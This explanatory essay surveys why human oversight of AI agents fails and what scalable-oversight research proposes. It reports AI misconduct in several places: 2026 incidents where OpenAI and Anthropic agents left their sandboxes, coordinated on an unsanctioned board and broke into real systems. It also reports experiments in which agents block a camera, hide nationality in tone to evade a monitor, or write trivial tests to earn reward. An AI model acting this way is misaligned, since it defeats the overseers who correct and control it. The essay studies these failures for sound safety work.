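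Some caution is still worthwhile when the overseer has a specific danger in mind. On the original map, the safe route costs only two extra steps. If the overseer thinks there is a probability u that the box will get stuck, and a stuck box would cost D points, they should prefer the safe route whenever

u × D > 2

With D = 10, an overseer needs to be at least 20% sure that the corner is a problem. With D = 1,000, 0.2% is enough. But an overseer who has never considered that the box might get stuck will choose the short route however large D is.

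## Why does oversight fail more easily in new and high-stakes settings?

People learn about most hazards from their own or other people's accidents. Few accidents have happened yet in a new setting, so even a careful overseer may not know what to look for. When the stakes are high, the first accident would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. Developers can test a Blocker or an overseer beforehand, but showing that a failure is very rare takes an enormous number of tests.

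### How many clean tests rule out a rare failure?

Suppose a Blocker misses each dangerous action with probability p, and developers try it on n independent dangerous cases. The probability that it catches them all is (1 − p)^n. If it does catch them all, the developers can be 95% confident that p is no larger than the value at which such a clean result would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

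The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. The last column of the table assumes 0.8 seconds per case, the time a person needed to judge a frame of Pong.

| Cases without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Time to label the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 4 minutes |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 6.7 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 670 hours |

A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developers would need about 4.7 million cases to show a miss rate of at most one in a million. Even at that rate, if 10,000 robots each attempted one dangerous action a day, the Blocker would let one through about every 100 days.

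The 670-hour estimate also holds only if somebody has already collected three million dangerous cases. Once the agent had learned to play Pong, only about one frame in 100,000 was dangerous, so a person would have to watch for about 7,600 years to find three million dangerous frames. Developers can stage dangerous cases in a simulation instead, but then they test only the dangers they thought of.

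That matters because the bound covers only situations like those in the sample. Suppose 1% of the dangerous situations in customers' homes are of a kind that the tests left out, and the Blocker misses half of these. Its overall miss rate is then at least 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the one in a million that the tests seemed to support. More tests of the old kind would never reveal this, or a hazard that the people labelling the cases don't recognise.

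In a new setting, n starts at zero. After 30 days without an accident, the same formula rules out only daily accident probabilities above roughly 10%.

### Calling for help when something looks new

An agent that can tell when it is somewhere unfamiliar could stop and ask a person, as Parenting does and as the theorems on asking for help require. In 2019, OATML, a machine learning group at Oxford, studied the closely related problem of getting agents to avoid a danger they already know in a place they have never seen, as a person avoids touching a hot oven in a stranger's kitchen.

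The agents were trained on a limited number of small maps with lava and then had to cross new maps without further learning. Agents that were perfect on the training maps could still walk into the lava on new ones. Adding a Blocker reduced these deaths. Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks also reduced them, because it weakened the effect of one network overestimating a fatal step.

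Averaging did not significantly help in CoinRun, a platform game with jumps. But OATML also used disagreement among several agents to predict when a person should step in. Including disagreement improved the predictions when the agents had practised on only ten levels and the catastrophe was one step away. It helped less with a ten-step window or after practice on 200 levels. A jump can take about five steps to land and the agent can't change course in mid-air, so a warning one step ahead may well come too late.

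Avoiding lava is now easy for agents that start with general knowledge, and the harder cases for them look like ordinary office work. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents, which operate websites and applications through the screen, on routine tasks in which a fact about a person made the requested action harmful. When this fact was on a page the agent had to pass through, an agent based on a DeepSeek model always received the page before deciding, but it still carried out the action in 39–87% of runs, depending on the page.

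The results were worse when the fact was in an email that the agent didn't need to open. One configuration never opened the email and did the harmful thing in 98.7% of runs. Another opened it in 6% of runs and did the harmful thing in 92.7%, but it stopped in eight of the nine runs in which it opened the email. A version that reasoned at more length opened the email about half the time. It did the harmful thing in 14% of the runs in which it had read the email and 88% of those in which it hadn't.

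A novelty detector would probably not have flagged anything, because a routine form looks equally familiar whether or not submitting it will hurt somebody. The agent had to look for a fact with no cue on the screen to do so, and a person who sees only the same screens has the same problem.

Developers can make the alarm more sensitive so that the agent also asks about things that look only slightly unusual, but overseers will then have more questions to answer.

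### What people notice when they supervise agents

An overseer who reads a command and doesn't see the danger lacks knowledge, and may need an explanation or a more expert colleague. Other overseers lack attention, and approve without reading a command they would have recognized as dangerous. Sterz and colleagues treat attention as part of self-control, separate from knowledge, and give the example of a person monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander. A course on road hazards wouldn't help this person much. An overseer may also lack time, which calls for a slower agent or automatic limits, or lack the authority to stop what they can see is wrong.

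The largest recent experiment is mostly about attention. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, where after enough requests people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests. That rate isn't alarming by itself, because most commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they seem to push back when a request is less routine.

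To study how people respond to unsafe commands, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these numbers to promote an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had none of their own code at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Those who reached their fiftieth request may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, even 17% is very low for commands meant to be obviously dangerous, and it is hard to believe that most testers read them and saw nothing wrong. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner said they paid less attention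 as the requests became familiar, and another often approved them without much thought because of a deadline.

Expertise matters more when the fault is hard to see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks each and a coding agent to do them with. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, though they knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

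| Self-rated skill in Python | Participants | Hidden defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The groups at either end are tiny, but the trend is consistent with lack of knowledge being part of the problem. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed the defect. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they had, so an overseer who asks for a second opinion only when unsure would rarely have asked for one in those cases.

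Even advanced programmers missed many defects, and some of the results suggest that attention was a factor. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They can't have learned much Python in that time, although they may have learned what kind of defect to expect. Seeing a failure also seemed to make people briefly more attentive. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This comparison rests on few people, so I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, but the direction fits the Anthropic experiment.

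Speed makes supervision harder even for people who know what to look for and are trying. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people watch an agent use websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or defaults that favour the seller. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent, often because they ended the task as soon as it did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, often missing actions because the screen changed so fast. Participants also had limited authority, because the agent asked for confirmation before placing an order but chose among valid options without consulting them.

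A written record of the agent's actions lets people check the work afterwards at their own pace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of such records. People still struggled with assumptions built into the agent's work, and their idea of a correct answer changed as they went. Checking afterwards is also too late for actions that nobody can undo.

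In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) argued that slowing a machine down to human speed often removes the reason for using it. He proposed that people set limits in advance and that the system alert them only when it detects unusual behaviour. This gives people more time, but it has the same weakness as any novelty alarm.

### Agents that left their test environments

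The most serious incidents of 2026 happened at companies with far more expertise than the average user of a coding agent. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged messages, reached the internet, and broke into parts of the research systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were mainly looking for solutions to their test tasks.

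For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026) reports, in a summary with the same title, that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI says its version of the program did not make the check that worried the agents.

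OpenAI used sandboxes because it had anticipated that an agent might try to get out. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the incident combined unexpected coordination between agents with previously unknown flaws in supporting software. OpenAI had also given the agents tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

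But people at OpenAI saw parts of the problem weeks before the intrusion. The last column of this table is an interpretation of the published timeline.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent use the message board and saw agents reach the internet against the rules | A report to the people who could act on it |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a test whose agents were using the board; on-call staff advised that nobody had to stop the test | Knowledge of what this behaviour could lead to |
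| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had taken over a shared internal service, repaired it and let testing resume; the leaders in charge did not grasp the significance of the board | Knowledge among those with authority |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face; no monitor was reading their reasoning | Attention |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and discover its part in the intrusion | Time, since the intrusion was a week old |

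The gap in monitoring arose because OpenAI had concentrated on internal use of its best models and on its main training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That warning would have been valuable, because the agents needed under 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face server to high-level access across several groups of servers. But OpenAI improved those monitors with hindsight, so they might do less well against a hazard it hasn't anticipated.

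Anthropic's incidents began with a simpler mistake, a configuration error that left an internet connection open during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, and they then gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on this one setting when it needed several layers of defence.

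Anthropic initially reported three incidents and attributed them mainly to operational failures, since the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. In a later assessment, it added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards dismissing evidence that the systems were real, and that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks. One type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. The situation looked like a familiar exercise, and that kind of familiarity prevents requests for help.

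Anthropic had tested its models before release, but never on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Tests can also easily miss rare failures. Anthropic found the first three incidents in six of about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 23,500. If runs were independent, a test of 3,000 runs would have had an 88% chance of showing nothing. They weren't independent, since four of the six involved attacks on the same target in the same exercise. A much smaller test that included that exercise might therefore have found the problem, while a much larger one without it could have missed it.

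### Which training stopped, and why

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and using the research model behind most of the intrusion, along with models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, which lasted two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), OpenAI strengthened its research systems and tested them against attack. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, while smaller runs tested the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

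Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal tests. For several weeks it also stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (automatically scored tasks on which a model practises). According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments had to wait for a manual review.

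In the spring, Anthropic was already producing environments faster than it could manually review them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training. Anthropic doesn't say whether these reviewers misunderstood the warnings or had too many to read properly. Better explanations would help with the first problem, and fewer warnings would help with the second.

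The new measures address attention, authority and time more directly than overseers' knowledge. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the June alert had counted as severe, the on-call staff would not have needed to understand what the message board could lead to before pausing the activity. Anthropic has added a broken exercise with no permitted solution to its tests, and says the tests are likely to have other gaps.

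## Can overseers be helped to recognise hazards they would miss?

Better monitoring and clearer authority do little to help an overseer who sees a hazard but doesn't recognise it. Researchers have proposed two remedies. One is to improve the overseer's judgement, usually with the help of other AI systems. The other is to limit what the agent can gain from the overseer's mistakes. The first remedy expands the set of strategies that human experts can understand, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares to the area lit by a spotlight, and the second keeps the agent within that set.

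Researchers call the first remedy scalable oversight. It covers methods that help people judge work they could not judge reliably unaided.

### Helpers that people can check

Leike and colleagues proposed one such method, recursive reward modelling, in their 2018 paper on reward modelling. It works as follows:

1. People train helper systems with ordinary reward modelling, on small tasks that they can judge unaided.
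2. They use the helpers to evaluate an agent's work on a harder task.
3. They train a reward model on these assisted judgements and use it to train the agent.
4. The agent becomes a helper for tasks that are harder still.

Suppose a robot plans to clean a house. One helper could list every product the plan uses, and another could look up how those products react. A person can test both helpers on products whose reactions are well known. With their help, an overseer who had never heard that bleach reacts with ammonia would find out before the robot mixed them. This works if the evaluation splits into parts that people can judge and if somebody thinks of the right parts, because people won't train a helper to look for chemical reactions if they haven't thought of them.

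Early evidence for assisted judgement was encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people work on difficult tasks while chatting with an unreliable language model. Participants substantially outperformed both the model alone and their own unaided work.

But a chain of helpers fails if any link fails. If three links each work 90% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works 73% of the time. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate actual success rates using four games. In each, one language model, the Guard, tries to stop another, the Houdini, from evading its oversight. They rated each model in both roles and worked out how the ratings rise with general ability, measured by Elo scores from people's votes between chatbots. They then calculated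 how likely oversight is to succeed when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard. (In chess, a player 400 points behind can expect to win about one game in eleven.) The calculation allows for intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, and uses the number of steps that gives the highest chance of success.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
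|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge could score 50% there by tossing a coin. In Debate and Wargames, models with more general ability were better at overseeing (as Guards) but hardly better at evading oversight (as Houdinis), so oversight in those games should get easier as both sides improve together.

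These percentages are rough. The Houdinis misbehaved because they were instructed to, and many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a human. The Guards also knew what kind of trouble to expect, which an overseer may not. Finding a backdoor in a program is hard, but it is harder for someone who doesn't know that backdoors exist.

### Critics

A critic is a model that examines another model's work and points out faults. Critics could help overseers recognise unfamiliar hazards because checking a warning takes much less knowledge than coming up with it. An overseer who would never have thought of toxic gas can look up "bleach and ammonia" in a minute once a critic mentions the mixture.

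*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A model proposed a solution, a second copy of it (the critic) agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution and there was no critic. The score in the table, from 0 to 100, averages how well the judge identified correct solutions and how well it identified wrong ones.

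| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected hardly rose. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is the more valuable improvement for training, because an agent learns from every wrong solution that the judge accepts.

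Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairings that showed no gain. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the conditions make sense for human overseers too. An overseer who approves whenever the critic has no objection will miss every hazard the critic misses.

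A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues report that earlier studies found that critiques help people spot flaws in summaries and code, but also that critics sometimes invent problems.

### Debate

In the original 2018 proposal for debate, two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a judge picks the winner. In training, the winner earns the reward, which gives each system a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. This works only if the judge can tell who is right about the point that decides the dispute. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls this too demanding for weak judges and proposes that the models cooperate to reduce their disagreement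 to simple points the judge can verify.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. It had 507 participants and covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). About half of the participants started with a false belief about their topic. In one group, participants chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Another group instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, which was false half the time.

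| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from debate is statistically significant and is good evidence that hearing an opponent protects people better than questioning a lone advocate. But individual judges were still wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Judges were more often right when they were more confident. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but only 28% of the judgements remained.

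When language models were the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers who want to replace human judges with cheap models should therefore test the models first.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve maths problems. A weaker model judged its solutions without access to the correct answers. In the debate version, the model in training also played a critic who argued against each solution. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

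Without the critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, but avoiding the later collapse in accuracy matters more, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

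The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but also prevented the critic from explaining complicated faults properly. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably lead the players to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them.

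### A hard question is not an unknown hazard

In all these experiments, the judges were given the right question. They had to decide whether a program worked or a solution was correct, which was hard to check but not hard to think of. The study by Carro and colleagues came closest to presenting an unfamiliar hazard, because one topic was whether mirror life raises safety concerns, but the question already mentioned the danger.

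An overseer who approves the push that traps a box in a corner has a different problem, because it doesn't occur to them to ask whether the robot can get the box out again. A critic that is free to choose its objections could raise that question. None of these experiments measured how often this works. That would require showing people plans with hazards they don't know about, without telling the critic that there is anything to find, and counting both the hazards caught and the false alarms.

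Critics will probably do best on hazards that are new to the overseer but well documented elsewhere. A language model is trained on far more text about household chemicals than most people have read. It doesn't have this advantage with a danger nobody has written about, and it may also have learned the overseer's misconceptions from human writing.

Adding helpers solves this only if they miss different things. Suppose each of three critics misses 20% of hazards. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of hazards get past all three. If half of each critic's misses are hazards that all of them miss, about 10% get past, and adding more critics can't lower that below 10%. In the experiments by Elasky and by Kenton and their colleagues, the same model was both proposer and critic. Such a critic can catch slips but can't contribute knowledge that the proposer lacks.

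Carro and colleagues provide some evidence that using different models on a panel helps. They gave panels of seven language-model judges a mixture of true and false beliefs and let them discuss each question after the debate. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels drawn from five different models. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a difference that could be chance. In these uniform panels, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a wrong minority adopted the right answer 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Using different models is therefore a sensible precaution, but companies train their models on much of the same material, so all of them could share a misconception that is common in it.

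### Rewarding only steps that make sense in advance

The second remedy doesn't require anyone to notice the hazard. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call their version MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It targets harmful strategies that take several steps, such as tampering with a sensor now to earn more reward later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest value of

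r(s, a) + expected later rewards

If a strange first step leads to a large reward later, training makes that step more likely, whether or not anyone understands why it pays off. MONA removes the later rewards and puts the overseer's forecast in their place:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, given before anyone has seen the results. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only by taking steps whose purpose the overseer can see.

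The simplest of three experiments takes place on a grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors it and ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. If the agent gets one box in after ten steps, it earns 0.90. If it first blocks the camera with one box and then puts both in the hole, taking 30 steps, it earns 1.70, so ordinary training teaches it to block the camera. Under MONA, the agent gets credit for a push towards the camera only if the overseer considers it useful. An overseer who sees no point in the push won't give it credit, even if they don't recognise it as sabotage.

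The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed those tests. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then programs that did little more than pass them. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests it never saw.

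In the last experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model avoided the penalty by encoding the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern, then decided accordingly. Changing only the nationality on an application made this model's decisions much worse but didn't affect the MONA model's performance. This is MONA's most impressive result, because a human reading the rewritten applications one at a time would have had little chance of noticing the code.

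### Should results count?

MONA and maturation lead to opposite answers to this question. In maturation, Frye and Feige lengthen the clips that the overseer scores to make the agent more capable. As the clips get longer, a move that the overseer doesn't understand can win approval through its results. Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise version of MONA in which the agent optimises the rewards of the next few steps plus the overseer's approval of where they lead. This is close to how Frye and Feige's overseer scores a clip, but Farquhar and colleagues keep the number of steps small to make the agent safe.

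On the grid with the camera, a longer horizon made the agent more likely to learn to block the camera. An experiment with the loan applications is even closer to maturation, in which older policies finish the clip that the newest policy has begun. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model complete the decision, and based approval of the summary on how well the copy did instead of on the overseer's forecast. The model soon learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone again.

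Maturation, which shows overseers the outcomes, is still the better method when they can recognise good outcomes but can't foresee them, as in chess or in the garden. MONA is better when an outcome can look good while hiding damage, which seems the safer assumption for possible catastrophes. Farquhar and colleagues make the same criticism of hindsight feedback, which reduces flattery and exaggeration but lets results back into the reward.

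They rank possible sources of approval from safest to least safe:

| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent can only take steps that this overseer could build on |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | The overseer may be wrong about what the agent will do |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market | The forecaster may predict a high reward without mentioning that the plan is a hack |
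| The overseer finishes the task, for example in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | The same as ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be the right one in many cases.

Approval based on a forecast can be wrong if the forecast is wrong. An overseer who thinks the robot can undo the push that traps the box will approve it, and MONA doesn't prevent this because the push is a single step. Nor does it prevent flattery, or a program that simply contains the expected answers to its tests, since both also take only one step. Farquhar and colleagues reply that single steps are usually easier to judge, and that developers should combine MONA with scalable oversight and make the steps small enough for the overseer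 to evaluate. They also found that approval doesn't have to be accurate. When they added a lot of random noise to it on the grid, some planning horizons still led to good behaviour without blocking the camera. But the errors of an overseer with a misconception aren't random.

### When the overseer sees the danger but not the way out

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies how an overseer can still be useful when they recognise a danger but don't know what the agent should do instead. It leaves a trained agent unchanged and adds a layer with two players. At each step, the AI player chooses between "play" and "ask", while the human player chooses between "trust" and "oversee". If the AI asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the agent's proposed action or shut the agent down. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

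Both players receive the same reward, which penalises unsafe actions heavily and each "ask" and "oversee" slightly. They learn separately when oversight is worth the penalty. In the first test, the penalties were 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Leaving aside delays, oversight that reliably prevents an unsafe action is therefore worthwhile whenever the probability of that action exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4%.

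That test used a grid of 10 by 12 cells. The agent first learned an efficient route, and the researchers then put lava across it in three places. The simulated human could tell which actions led straight into lava but knew nothing about the goal, and picked a safe action at random. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the agent still reached its goal. By then, the agent asked and the human oversaw on 28% of steps, down from about half at the start.

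The second test used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant operates email, payment services, smart locks and other tools on vague instructions. For example, a user wants guests to have access to a smart lock but doesn't make clear which guests or for how long. Separately trained copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters played the AI and the human. In 30 scenarios they had not trained on, the results averaged over ten runs were:

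| | Risky decisions | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| AI asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Human" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

This uses attention very efficiently, and it suggests that an overseer needn't be an expert at the task. However, the researchers had specified in advance which actions were unsafe and which decisions were risky, and the players learned from penalties for violations. The overseer therefore doesn't need to know a good alternative, but somebody still needs to know the hazard. Overman and Bayati also prove that, with a shared reward, the human is never worse off when the AI gains by acting alone. But both players' gains are measured using the same list of unsafe actions, so neither is penalised for a hazard missing from the list. In this setup, the human also can't intervene unless the AI asks.

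### What caution costs

All of these safeguards have drawbacks. Overman and Bayati bound the loss in expected return from theirs. If each correction reduces expected return by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 10 points, as much as the agent earned for reaching the goal in the lava test.

The performance lost by using MONA is harder to calculate. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained this way will, almost by definition, earn less reward than one trained ordinarily. They give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought it was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move beforehand would probably have rated it poorly, and an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty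 learning it.

But Go has an exact measure of success. When a task's measure is flawed, a baffling strategy with a high score may be brilliant or may only exploit the flaw, and the overseer can't tell which. In the programming experiment, the reward that MONA gave up had come from trivial tests, so losing it made the programs better. MONA also sacrifices much less performance than the extreme caution of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, because it allows new actions as long as the overseer can see their point. Developers can also limit the loss by allowing a planning horizon of a few steps, or by reserving MONA for cases where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable.

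In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because people could probably still detect reward hacking and correct it before it did catastrophic harm. That advice looks weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Waiting for clearer evidence also has a drawback, because developers will see less of it as agents get better at hiding such behaviour.
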